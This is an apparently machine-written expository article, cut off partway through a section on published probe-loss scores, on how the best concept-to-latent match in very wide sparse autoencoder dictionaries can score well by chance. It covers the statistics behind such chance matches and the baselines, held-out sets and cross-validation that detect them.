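# Chance Matches Between Concepts and Latents in Very Wide Sparse Dictionaries, and the Baselines That Detect Them

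## What it means to match a concept to a latent, and how luck gets in

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a neural network computes internally. One of their main tools is the sparse dictionary, a large set of directions used to break down the network's internal activity. Only a few directions are active on any one input. They usually get such a dictionary by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the network. Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent, and researchers hope that many latents correspond to ideas a person would recognise, such as French text or a knight on a particular chess square.

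To check whether a dictionary has learned a concept, researchers commonly take labelled examples, look for the latent whose activity best predicts the labels, and conclude that it has if the prediction is good enough. But a dictionary may have a million latents, and the best of a million predictors can score well by chance even if the dictionary never learned the concept. A match score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score that the same search produces when there is nothing to find.

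### Activation vectors and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector and written $\mathbf{x}$. This vector has 2,304 entries in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in much of this research. Individual entries are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, under which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. An activation vector would then be a weighted sum of a few feature directions from a very large set.

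An SAE is a small network that tries to undo that sum. Its encoder computes one number for each of its $m$ latents:

$$\mathbf{z} = W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is one latent's encoder direction, and $z_i$ is large when the activation vector points strongly along it. A sparsity rule then sets most of these numbers to zero. The TopK rule keeps the $K$ largest. The JumpReLU rule gives each latent a threshold $\theta_i$, which the SAE learns in training:

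$$f_i = z_i \ \text{ if } z_i > \theta_i, \quad \text{otherwise } f_i = 0$$

The result $f_i$ is the latent's activation, and a latent "fires" when it is above zero. The decoder rebuilds the original vector from the few latents that fired:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights so that $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ comes close to $\mathbf{x}$ while few latents fire. It doesn't use human concepts, so linking a latent to a concept requires a separate comparison afterwards. That is why McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, prefer "latents" for what the SAE learns and keep "features" for what the model itself represents. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) favours the same usage because whether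 latents and features are the same has yet to be established.

A dictionary's width is its number of latents, $m$. In May 2024, according to DeepScience's overview of the field, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. The public suites of 2025 and 2026 are narrower. McDougall and colleagues provide dictionaries of about a million latents at four layers of each of five Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides dictionaries of up to 128K latents for the Qwen models.

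Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAEs, lists an older public dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 1,048,576 latents, an average of 107 of them active at a time. The dictionary has about 455 latents for every dimension of the activation vector, and its average latent fires on roughly one token in ten thousand. Dictionaries of this size are also getting easier to train. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire trained one with the same number of latents on a single GPU, though only for 200 steps, to show that it runs.

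The number of candidates for a match is the number of latents searched, which can be much smaller than a paper's headline total. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) spread their millions of latents over many dictionaries of 16K or 65K each. Someone who looks for a concept in one dictionary chooses among at most 65K candidates, while someone who searches every layer and reports the best match chooses among all the millions.

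### The search for a best match

Take the concept "this biography describes a nurse". Profession is one of the concept types in *SAEBench* by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs. The researcher first collects biographies of nurses (positive examples) and of other people (negative examples), then runs each one through the model and the SAE and records the activation of every latent. A biography has many tokens and the comparison needs one number per latent, so *SAEBench* averages over the tokens. The outcome is a table with one row per biography and $m$ columns. Next comes a match score for every column, that is, a number for how well that latent's activation predicts the labels. The researcher keeps the column with the highest score:

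$$\text{best match for concept } c \;=\; \max_{i \le m}\; \text{score}(f_i, c)$$

If the maximum clears some threshold, the concept counts as present in the dictionary.

The common match scores are easiest to see on a few numbers. Here are invented activations of one latent on ten biographies, the first four of them nurses:

| Biography | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
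| Nurse? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Activation | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If any activation above zero counts as a "yes", the latent fires on five biographies, three of which describe nurses. Precision is the share of firings that are correct, 3/5 = 0.60. Recall is the share of nurse biographies on which the latent fires, 3/4 = 0.75. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, here 0.67, and is high only when both precision and recall are high. Accuracy, the share of all ten biographies that the latent gets right, is 0.70.

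AUROC needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a random positive example has a higher activation than a random negative one, with ties counting half. The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The positive example has the higher activation in 17 of them and ties in 4, so the AUROC is (17 + 2)/24 = 0.79.

An uninformative latent gets a different score on each of these metrics. Its AUROC is about 0.5, or exactly 0.5 if it never fires. Its F1 depends on how common the concept is. Here, a latent that fires on every biography has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.4, so its F1 is 0.57 even though it carries no information about the concept. The 0.67 above is only 0.10 higher. Accuracy also depends on how common the concept is, and answering "no" every time scores 0.60.

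The cut-off is one more thing to search over. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games, where the state of the board supplies exact labels. They tried ten cut-offs for each latent, from zero to nine tenths of its maximum activation, and defined the coverage of a list of concepts $G$ as the average best F1:

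$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\ \max_{t}\ \max_{i}\ F_1(f_i, t;\, g)$$

In the nurse table, a cut-off at two tenths of the maximum removes the false alarm at 0.3 and raises F1 from 0.67 to 0.75 without changing the latent or the examples. The chess list has 768 concepts (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares), and the wider dictionaries in that work had 8,192 latents. Trying ten cut-offs per latent gives 81,920 candidate detectors per concept and about 63 million comparisons for the whole list, even though a dictionary of that size is tiny by current standards.

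Other rules use precision alone. For a second measure, Karvonen and colleagues accepted a latent as a detector of a board property if its precision was at least 0.95, then tested the accepted latents on 1,000 separate games. The separate test matters because a latent that rarely fires can easily have high precision. In the nurse table, any cut-off between 0.9 and 1.4 gives a precision of 1.0, based on only two biographies.

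### Why the winner may score well anyway

The search always returns a best match, even when no latent is related to the concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives an example from a set of bird photographs. For the concept "purple underparts", none of the four images that the match retrieved showed a bird with purple underparts. Very few photographs in the set do, and the paper's explanation is that the SAE had too little material to learn a latent for the concept. There are at least four reasons why a latent can be the best match for a concept the dictionary has not learned, and more than one may apply to the same match.

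The simplest kind is sampling luck, where the score comes from the particular examples in the table and disappears on new ones. If a million latents fired like fair coins, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing with all ten nurse labels, and about a thousand of them would look like perfect nurse detectors. That figure isn't a good estimate for real latents, which fire far less than half the time and are not independent of one another. But the best score from luck alone still rises with the number of latents and falls with the number of examples.

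Random alignment produces a different kind of chance match. Biographies of nurses presumably differ from other biographies, on average, along some direction in activation space. A random direction is almost never exactly perpendicular to it, so a latent that reads along a random direction picks up a little of the difference, and among a million such latents some pick up noticeably more than the rest. This correlation is real and persists on new biographies, but training did not create it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that dictionaries with decoder directions frozen at random values predicted concepts from a single latent about as well as fully trained ones. They take this to suggest that dictionary size alone can inflate the score.

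A match can also come from inherited structure, which is information about the concept that was already in the input or comes with the architecture. A network with random weights still turns different texts into different activation vectors. The word "nurse" enters such a network as the same vector every time, so an SAE trained on it may well find a latent for that word, and that latent would be good at identifying biographies of nurses. In the board-game work, Karvonen and colleagues got a coverage of 0.27 for Othello from a network with random weights, compared with 0.52 from the trained one.

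Confounded labels are a problem with the examples themselves. For one of its tests, *SAEBench* builds a set of biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. On that set, a latent for gender scores exactly as well as a latent for profession. Most confounds are accidental and less obvious. For instance, source code often opens with a licence notice, which could reveal the programming language without any of the code, so *SAEBench* drops the first 150 characters of each file as an admittedly crude precaution. More data from the same source does not help, because the new examples carry the same confound.

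| Reason for the high score | What happens on new examples | Control that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling luck | The score falls | Held-out examples, shuffled labels, corrections for many tests |
| Random alignment | The score holds | Random directions, dictionaries with frozen random weights |
| Inherited structure | The score holds | Dictionaries trained on a randomly initialized model |
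| Confounded labels | The score holds as long as the confound does | Examples in which the concept and the confound come apart |

Testing on held-out examples is the most familiar of these controls, and *SAEBench* does it routinely. It picks the latent whose average activation differs most between positives and negatives on 4,000 examples, fits a simple classifier to that latent, and reports the accuracy on 1,000 others. This controls for most of the sampling luck, but it doesn't rule out the other causes of a high score listed in the table.

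### Three claims that need different baselines

Much of the confusion about match scores comes from running together three statements that sound alike.

The claim that a latent predicts a concept is about activations and labels. A good score on examples that weren't used to choose the latent is enough to support it, provided the labels correctly mark the concept. This is enough for someone who only wants a detector, since a latent that aligns with the concept by chance is still usable if it works on new data.

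"The dictionary learned the concept" is a claim about what training the SAE achieved. To support it, the match has to beat the best match from a dictionary on the same activations whose directions training could not shape. Good reconstruction cannot replace that comparison. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some active far more often than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on these activations. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all from among the most frequent.

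The claim "the model learned the concept" is about the language model's training, which happened before anyone built a dictionary. The baseline for this claim is the same kind of SAE trained on a language model with the same architecture but random weights.

None of the three can substitute for another. In the chess model, linear probes (classifiers trained with labels on the whole activation vector) scored 0.98 on the board properties, while the best SAE coverage was 0.48. The model apparently held nearly all of that information in an easily readable form, but the dictionary had no good single latent for much of it. The SAE on an untrained network is the opposite case. Its dictionary learned something, and its latent for the word "nurse" predicts the concept, but the model had learned nothing.

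## How the best score rises with the number of latents

Sampling luck is the easiest to quantify of the reasons a best match can mislead. Suppose that none of the $m$ latents is related to the concept. Each one still scores a little above or below chance. Over repeated samples of examples, a latent's score would follow a roughly normal distribution centered on chance, and the standard error measures its spread. The best match is then the highest of $m$ draws from this distribution.

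### The highest of many chance scores

The upper tail of a normal curve shrinks about as fast as $e^{-t^2/2}$, where $t$ is the distance above chance in standard errors. Among $m$ unrelated latents, roughly $m\,e^{-t^2/2}$ score higher than $t$. That number falls to one at

$$t = \sqrt{2\ln m}$$

so the best of them should lie about $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard errors above chance. This comes to 3.72 for 1,000 latents and 5.26 for a million.

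Both figures are too high. The true tail is thinner than $e^{-t^2/2}$ by a factor of about $2.5t$, or 13 at the height in question, and a million unrelated latents have only about a 7% chance of producing even one score above 5.26. A paper on random graphs, *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), gives the expected maximum of $m$ independent normal scores with a correction term:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max] \approx \sqrt{2\ln m} - \frac{\ln\ln m + \ln 4\pi - 2\gamma}{\sqrt{8\ln m}}, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.577$$

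This gives 3.27 and 4.88, compared with exact values of 3.24 and 4.86. Increasing $m$ does not fix the shortcut's error, because normal maxima approach their limiting distribution extremely slowly. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) cites a 1979 result by Hall on this point. *On the norming constants for normal maxima* (2013) gives a closed formula that is even more accurate, but computing the maximum numerically is just as easy for any particular width.

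The exact expected maximum is 3.24 standard errors for a thousand latents, 3.85 for ten thousand, 4.38 for a hundred thousand and 4.86 for a million. Each tenfold increase in width adds only about half a standard error.

### From standard errors to AUROC

How much half a standard error matters depends on the number of labels. For AUROC, with $n_1$ positive and $n_2$ negative examples and no ties, the standard error of an unrelated latent is

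$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2+1}{12\,n_1 n_2}}$$

With 50 examples of each kind, the standard deviation of a latent's AUROC under chance is $\sqrt{101/30{,}000} = 0.058$. The expected best AUROC among 1,000 independent latents is therefore $0.5 + 3.24 \times 0.058 = 0.69$, and among a million it is 0.78. The last three columns of the table below give the expected best AUROC for three sizes of labelled set.

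| Unrelated latents | $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ | Exact expected maximum | 50 + 50 examples | 500 + 500 | 5,000 + 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 65,536 | 4.71 | 4.29 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 1 million | 5.26 | 4.86 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 16 million | 5.76 | 5.39 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

With 50 examples of each kind, going from a thousand latents to sixteen million, about the width of the GPT-4 dictionary, raises the best chance score from 0.69 to 0.81. With a million latents, cutting the examples from 5,000 of each kind to 50 raises it from 0.53 to 0.78. The chance score therefore rises much more slowly with width than with the loss of labels. A researcher who replaces a dictionary of a thousand latents with one of a million needs only about 2.25 times as many labels to keep the chance score the same, because the best score's distance above 0.5, measured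 in standard errors, grows by half, and the standard error falls with the square root of the sample size.

An AUROC of 0.69 from pure noise is high enough to mislead, even at modest widths. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), which looks for physics concepts among only 1,024 latents, notes that some may appear strongly associated with a concept purely by chance, and does not treat an association alone as sufficient. Chance scores are much lower with the 4,000 selection examples in *SAEBench*. If half of those examples are positive, the best of a million unrelated latents should reach an AUROC of about 0.54.

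Adding negatives helps only up to a point, because the standard error cannot fall below $1/\sqrt{12 n_1}$, where $n_1$ is the number of positives. With 50 positives and 5,000 negatives, it is 0.041, already close to that limit, and the best score among a million unrelated latents would still be about 0.70. The size of the smaller class determines how much scores vary by chance, so the rarest concepts in a list are the most likely to have high-scoring chance matches.

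Statisticians have studied the same problem outside neural networks. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, define the maximum spurious correlation as the best correlation that a search finds between a response and a set of $p$ unrelated variables. For a search over single, independent variables, they derive that $n$ times the squared maximum is near $2\ln p - \ln\ln p$, give or take a random amount that doesn't grow with $p$. The standard error of a correlation is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so this is the $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ rule with its first correction, with $p$ in place of $m$. They also show that, for normal data, the problem is equivalent to finding how close the nearest of $p$ random points on a sphere is to a fixed pole. In a dictionary, the points are random latent directions and the pole is the concept direction.

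Their real-data example has 47,292 gene-expression measurements for 90 people, which is comparable to a mid-sized dictionary with as many latents, tested on 90 labelled examples. If the measurements were independent, the law would predict a best chance correlation of about 0.45 with any single measurement.

### What sparsity changes

The normal curve describes the scores poorly when there are very few examples. With ten positives and ten negatives, the AUROC formula would put the best of a million latents at 1.14, although AUROC cannot exceed 1. Counting outcomes directly works better, as with the coin-like latents and the ten nurse labels. A latent that fires on half of all inputs, regardless of the concept, fires on all ten positives and none of the negatives with probability $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. A dictionary of 16.8 million such latents should therefore contain about 16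 perfect matches by chance.

Real latents fire far less often than that. In the dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, between 80 and 320 of 73,728 latents were active on each token, so the average latent fired on 0.1% to 0.4% of tokens. Suppose that each of the 16.8 million latents fires at random on 1% of inputs. The probability that one of them fires on exactly five of the ten positives is

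$$\binom{10}{5}(0.01)^5(0.99)^5 \approx 2.4\times 10^{-8}$$

and the expected number of such latents in the whole dictionary is about 0.4. A perfect match is out of the question.

Ties, which count as half, hold a rare latent's AUROC down as well, because it is silent on both members of most pairs. If one looks only at whether the latent fires, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(\text{share of positives it fires on} - \text{share of negatives it fires on})$$

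A latent that fires on no negatives gets an AUROC of 0.75 if it fires on half of the positives, but only 0.55 if it fires on a tenth of them. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, the best of a million latents that each fire on a random 1% of inputs usually fires on six or seven positives and no negatives. Its AUROC is 0.56 or 0.57, compared with the earlier estimate of 0.78 for latents that give every example a different score.

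Sparse dictionaries are still subject to sampling luck, partly because researchers often score whole documents rather than single tokens. A latent that fires on one token in a thousand fires in about 18% of 200-token passages. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, studied a dictionary of 32,768 latents on 4,096 movie-review sentences, and the ten latents most useful for predicting sentiment fired on between 5% and 74% of inputs. These rates are not typical of the dictionary, because Enkhbayar first kept only the 512 most active latents. But they show that the dictionary contains frequent latents, which are the ones most likely to reach a high AUROC by chance. If 10,000 of a million latents fire often enough for their chance AUROCs to follow the normal curve, the best of those 10,000 should reach 0.72 on 50 positives and 50 negatives.

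Precision lacks this protection. Of the million latents that fire at random on 1% of inputs, about 8,400 should fire on at least three of the 50 positives and no negatives, giving each a precision of 1.0. Ranking by precision or a similar score therefore tends to fill the top places with latents supported by very little evidence. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a case from dictionaries of 6,144 to 8,192 latents trained on small Pythia language models. The twelve "most selective" latents that came up first had top tokens that occurred only 3 to 29 times in held-out text. Ranking by how often a latent fires instead returned latents that were nearly always on and had "the" as their top token.

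Latents that never fire cannot have the best score. *ELROND* (2026), a paper on image-generating diffusion models, counts the latents that fired at least once as the dictionary grew and the training data stayed the same. There were 1,497 at a width of 2,048 and 9,228 at a width of 65,536. The dictionary became 32 times as wide, but the number of latents that could match anything grew only sixfold. Because the expected best score depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, cutting them from 65,536 to 9,228 lowers the expected best AUROC by only about 0.03 with 50 examples of each kind.

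### Overlapping latents and related examples

The formulas so far assume that each latent has an independent chance of scoring high by luck. Two latents that always fire together get the same score, so they provide only one such chance. When labels are unrelated to either latent, the two latents' scores are about as correlated as their activations. The effective number of candidates is the number of independent latents that would give the same expected maximum score as the actual, correlated ones.

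Particle physicists have dealt with this problem for decades and call it the look-elsewhere effect. When they search for a new particle of unknown mass, they scan a range of masses for a bump in the data, and the largest random fluctuation in that range can look like a discovery. Neighbouring masses share most of their data, so a scan over a continuous range behaves like a limited number of separate searches. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) describes an example in which 100 simulated experiments with no particle in them were enough to estimate that number as 5.58.

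How much overlap between latents lowers the expected maximum depends on how the overlap is arranged. If a million latents came in groups of ten near-copies, there would be 100,000 effective candidates, and the expected maximum would drop only from 4.86 to 4.38 standard errors. Overlap across the whole dictionary lowers it more. If the scores of every pair of latents had a correlation of 0.5, the expected maximum would be $\sqrt{0.5} \times 4.86 = 3.44$ standard errors, about the same as for 2,000 independent latents. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* also states that the expected maximum of $m$ normal scores is at most $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard errors, whatever their correlations, so independent scores are close to the worst case. A researcher who knows nothing about the overlap can use this bound as a cautious upper limit.

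Latents in actual dictionaries can overlap a lot. In *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, Schuster (2024) trained a dictionary with 10,000 latents on descriptions of cells that had only 20 numbers each, accepting redundant latents so as not to miss anything. The 5,318 latents that stayed active were all computed from the same 20 numbers, so many of them presumably rank the cells in nearly the same order. Still, it takes a lot of overlap to change the chance score much. Fan and colleagues simulated 1,000 variables, first independent and then with a correlation of 0.8 among half of them, and found that the distribution of the maximum spurious correlation was not very different in the two cases. This makes sense because the other 500 variables were still independent, and the expected maximum of 500 normal scores is 3.04, not far below the 3.24 for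 1,000.

Overlap among the examples works in the opposite direction, and it matters more. Five thousand tokens from a hundred documents are not 5,000 independent observations. Tokens from one document share a topic, an author and often the same repeated phrases, so a latent that happens to respond to one of those documents gets credit many times over. Survey statisticians estimate the effective sample as

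$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(b-1)\rho}$$

where $b$ is the number of examples per document and $\rho$ is the correlation between examples from the same one. Suppose there are 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative tokens, in documents that each contribute 50 tokens of a single kind, with $\rho = 0.2$. The effective sample is about 460 of each kind. The expected best of a million latents is then 0.59 and not 0.53, and someone who counts tokens will take a score of 0.57 for a solid finding.

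Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, measured something similar in a real language model, Mistral-7B, with attention heads in place of latents. For each of the model's 1,024 heads, Robbani correlated the distances between demographic groups in the head's output with the distances between the same groups' answers in opinion surveys. To measure what chance alone produces, Robbani repeatedly shuffled the group labels, searched again for the best head and recorded its correlation each time. The 95th percentile of that best correlation was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the type of group.

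Those values are surprisingly high. There were 169 groups of six types, or about 28 per type, which gives about 380 pairs of groups to compare within each type. If the pairs were independent, the 95th percentile for the best of 1,024 heads would be about 0.20. But each group appears in 27 pairs, so one unusual group shifts many distances at once, and the effective sample is much smaller than the number of pairs. The heads also overlap with one another, which should have lowered the figure, but the dependence between pairs evidently outweighed that. For the same reason, in a later experiment with 12 pairs of groups and 20 questions for each, Robbani based the significance tests on the 12 pairs rather than the 240 items.

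### Measurements on real dictionaries

Few published studies measure how the best chance score grows with width on a real network's activations. One of them, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, reports the average best-match F1 for SAEs with untrained, random weights at six widths from 128 to 4,096 latents, using two labelled image collections and two vision models. The score rose steadily with width in all four combinations of collection and model, whether the match consisted of one latent or several.

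The direction of the change agrees with the theory, which predicts that the expected maximum of independent chance scores grows from about 2.6 to 3.6 standard errors over that range. The size of the increase is harder to interpret because firing frequency changes along with the number of candidates. With 32 latents active per image at every width, the average latent fires on 25% of images in the smallest dictionary and 0.8% in the largest. The random latents also take the embeddings of trained vision models as input, so the curves combine sampling luck with random alignment.

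Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured how large the best score gets by chance at a single width. They used a dictionary of about 32,000 latents for the small language model Qwen3-1.7B and compared each latent's average activation on two sets of the model's answers: 1,633 answers to introspective questions that used words about the mind, and 1,994 answers to practical requests such as recipes. The largest difference for any latent was 31.55. When they divided the same answers at random into sets of the original sizes, the largest difference averaged 1.43 over 200 splits.

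With thousands of answers, the highest score that any of the 32,000 latents reached by chance was far below the real result, as one would expect from the table of AUROC values. Both figures are raw activation differences, so latents with large activations dominate them, and the ratio of 22 does not carry over to AUROC or F1. The comparison also does not show which of the many differences between introspective answers and recipes the top-scoring latent responds to.

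### Searches larger than the dictionary

The $m$ in the formula counts every latent searched, including those in other layers and in other dictionaries trained on the same layer. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), SAEs that differ only in their random starting point learn many different latents, and when nine were compared, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one. A second dictionary therefore adds new candidates, but fewer than its total number of latents.

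Less obvious choices also add candidates. A researcher may try the average activation over a text, then the maximum, then the activation on the last token. Accepting latents that are inactive when the concept is present, as well as those that are active, doubles the number of candidates. Karvonen and colleagues tried ten cut-offs for each latent in their board-game work. This had a smaller effect than ten times as many latents would have, since neighbouring cut-offs classify most positions the same way.

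For single latents, the best chance score grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. Suppose a researcher searches 26 layers, with five dictionaries of a million latents at each, three ways of pooling tokens and both directions of association. That is 780 times as many candidates as in one dictionary. Even if they were all independent, the expected best AUROC on 50 positives and 50 negatives would rise from 0.78 to at most 0.85. But 0.85 looks like a convincing match, and a reader who knows only about the one dictionary in the final write-up would compare it with a chance baseline of 0.78.

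Combining latents makes high chance correlations far more likely. When a search can pick the best $s$ variables and fit a weighted sum of them, the correlation it reaches by chance grows roughly with the square root of $s$ until it nears 1. In the gene data, Fan and colleagues used a standard selection method to pick 25 of the 47,292 measurements, which together predicted the activity of a gene linked to nicotine addiction with a correlation of 0.92. They then estimated the correlation that the best combination of each size would reach if no measurement were related to the gene. The typical value was 0.56 for two measurements, 0.78 for five and 0.97 for fourteen, so the fit with 25 was no better than chance. A fit with only three reached 0.70, just above the 90th percentile of 0.69 for chance fits of that size. Methods that match a concept to a small group of latents can also produce chance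 matches this way, although most of them search less thoroughly and don't fit weights.

Nobody can say exactly how much such a search covers. Grosso and colleagues point out that a graduate student may count only the range scanned in one analysis, while the head of a research programme may count every analysis in it. The more searching is counted, the less remarkable the same fluctuation looks. In 1968 the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year, enough for several four-standard-error flukes, and remarked that turning a weaker fluke into a strong one takes only "a little enthusiasm". Particle physicists now correct for the search range of the published analysis and rely on a very strict discovery threshold to allow for the rest. Grosso and colleagues regard a corrected result as incomplete unless it states which range the correction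 covers. For a concept match, that means reporting every layer, dictionary, pooling rule and cut-off that the researcher tried, including those that produced no match.

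## Testing the chosen latent on examples not used to choose it

A researcher who holds back some of the labelled examples doesn't have to work out how large the search was. The researcher first divides the examples into a selection set and a held-out set, then uses the selection set to make every choice the final claim depends on: the latent, its sign (whether the concept makes it more or less active), the cut-off and the way of pooling tokens. With those choices fixed, the researcher computes the match score once on the held-out set and reports that score.

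If the chosen latent scores poorly on the held-out set and the researcher tries the runner-up on the same set, it becomes a second selection set. Using the held-out set to choose only the latent's sign also inflates the expected score. With 50 new positives and 50 new negatives, an unrelated latent has an expected AUROC of 0.50 if the sign is fixed in advance, but 0.55 if the researcher chooses it after looking at those examples.

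### Why the width of the dictionary stops mattering

Write $\hat\imath$ for the latent that wins on the selection set $S$, and $A_i$ for the AUROC that latent $i$ would have on unlimited data. Then the expected score on the held-out set $H$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{score}_H(f_{\hat\imath}) \mid S\big] = A_{\hat\imath}$$

After selection, $\hat\imath$ is one particular latent. The held-out examples were not used to choose it, so they give an unbiased estimate of how good it is. The best of a million unrelated latents should reach an AUROC of 0.78 on the 50 positives and 50 negatives used to select it. Its true AUROC is 0.5, so on 50 fresh examples of each kind it should score about 0.50, and 95% of latents selected this way should score between 0.39 and 0.61. The same holds for the best of 16 million, because the equation contains no maximum and no $m$.

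Other metrics drop to their own chance levels. If a share $p$ of the examples are positive and an unrelated latent fires on a share $r$ of them, its F1 drops to roughly $2pr/(p+r)$. When 40% of examples are positive, a latent that fires on 1% of them has a chance F1 of about 0.02.

A held-out set does not help the search find the right latent. Suppose a dictionary has one latent with a true AUROC of 0.75 and a million independent latents unrelated to the concept. With a selection set of 50 positive and 50 negative examples, the search picks the real latent only about one time in four, because the highest AUROC among the unrelated latents averages 0.78. In the other searches, the chosen latent correctly scores near 0.50 on the held-out set, and the researcher may conclude that the dictionary has no latent for the concept. With 500 examples of each kind, the search would pick the real latent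 almost every time. A low held-out score after a search on few labels is therefore poor evidence that no such latent exists. The selection set should usually get more of the examples, since it is used to compare a million latents and the held-out set is used to test only one.

Neuroscientists call evaluating a selection on the same data used to make it circular analysis, or double dipping. They argued about it heatedly in 2009, after critics pointed out that many brain-imaging studies had searched thousands of small volumes of brain for those whose activity correlated best with a measure of personality or emotion, and had then reported the correlation in those volumes. Defenders replied that the studies had corrected for the number of places tested. Such a correction helps establish that a correlation exists, but the critics objected to its reported size, which selection inflates even when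 the effect is real. Similarly, a permutation test can show that a latent matches a concept better than chance would predict, but measuring how good the match is requires fresh examples.

### Where to cut the data

The argument above holds only if the held-out examples are independent of the selection set, and tokens from the same document are not independent. In the earlier example, the 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative tokens come in batches of 50 from 200 documents, with a correlation of 0.2 within each document. Splitting the tokens at random puts about 25 from every document into each half. The best of a million unrelated latents then has an expected AUROC of 0.60 on the selection half and still 0.58 on the other half, because its high score comes mostly from which documents it happened to respond to, and those documents are in both halves. Splitting by document raises the selection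 score to 0.63, because each half now has fewer documents, but the held-out score drops to 0.50, the chance level.

The same applies to any unit that examples share, such as an author, an image or a template. If a script makes a thousand prompts by putting different names into five sentence frames, all the prompts from a given frame should go on the same side of the split. In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) splits by picture when searching the image generator SDXL for latents that correspond to a named object. Small patches of each picture are labeled as inside or outside the object, and Baker holds out 20% of the pictures so that no picture supplies patches to both sides.

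Baker then uses accuracy on the held-out pictures to decide how many latents to keep, taking the smallest group that reaches 95% of the accuracy of a classifier that uses all the latents. This is a sensible use of the pictures, but accuracy on them is no longer an unbiased measure of the group's performance, because it was used to choose the group's size. The final evaluation in *ESSI* therefore uses newly generated images.

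Choosing a layer or a dictionary by its held-out score biases that score upward, just as choosing a latent does. Suppose a researcher finds the best latent in each of five dictionaries at each of 26 layers, scores all 130 latents on 50 held-out examples of each kind, and reports the highest score. If none of the latents is related to the concept, the expected highest score is 0.65. The researcher can avoid this bias by using a selection set to pick a latent within each dictionary, a validation set to pick the dictionary, and a test set to score the one latent that is left.

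Fifty positive examples of a concept are usually too few to split into three sets. Cross-validation uses every example for both choosing and scoring, but in different rounds. The researcher divides the examples into five folds, chooses a latent on four of them, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been used once for scoring. Within each round, the latent is scored only on examples that were not used to choose it. If the layer also has to be chosen, the researcher must do so within the four folds, usually by running a smaller cross-validation inside them (nested cross-validation).

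The search may well choose different latents in different folds. The average score then estimates how well the search performs, not how well any single latent does, so the report should list the chosen latents alongside it. If they fire on nearly the same examples, they are near-copies, and it hardly matters which one is used. If they fire on different positives, that suggests the dictionary has divided the concept among several latents, in which case a single-latent score is the wrong measure. A researcher who wants to report one latent with its own score needs new labels.

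Selecting the same latent in all five folds of cross-validation is weaker evidence than it seems. Any two of the five selection sets share three quarters of their examples, so a latent that matches the concept by chance can be selected every time. Averaging its five scores then comes close to scoring it on the whole collection, including the examples used to select it. Selecting a latent separately on two disjoint halves of the data is a stricter check. If all the latents are unrelated and equally likely to be selected, two independent searches through a million of them will pick the same one about once in a million tries.

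### Which published scores are held out

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* set an early pattern in 2024. Its "probe loss" covers 61 yes-or-no tasks, including sentiment, language identification and the presence of particular phrases. For each task it fits a logistic classifier to every latent separately and records the lowest loss:

$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\ -\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)+(1-y)\log(1-\sigma(wz_i+b))\,\big]$$

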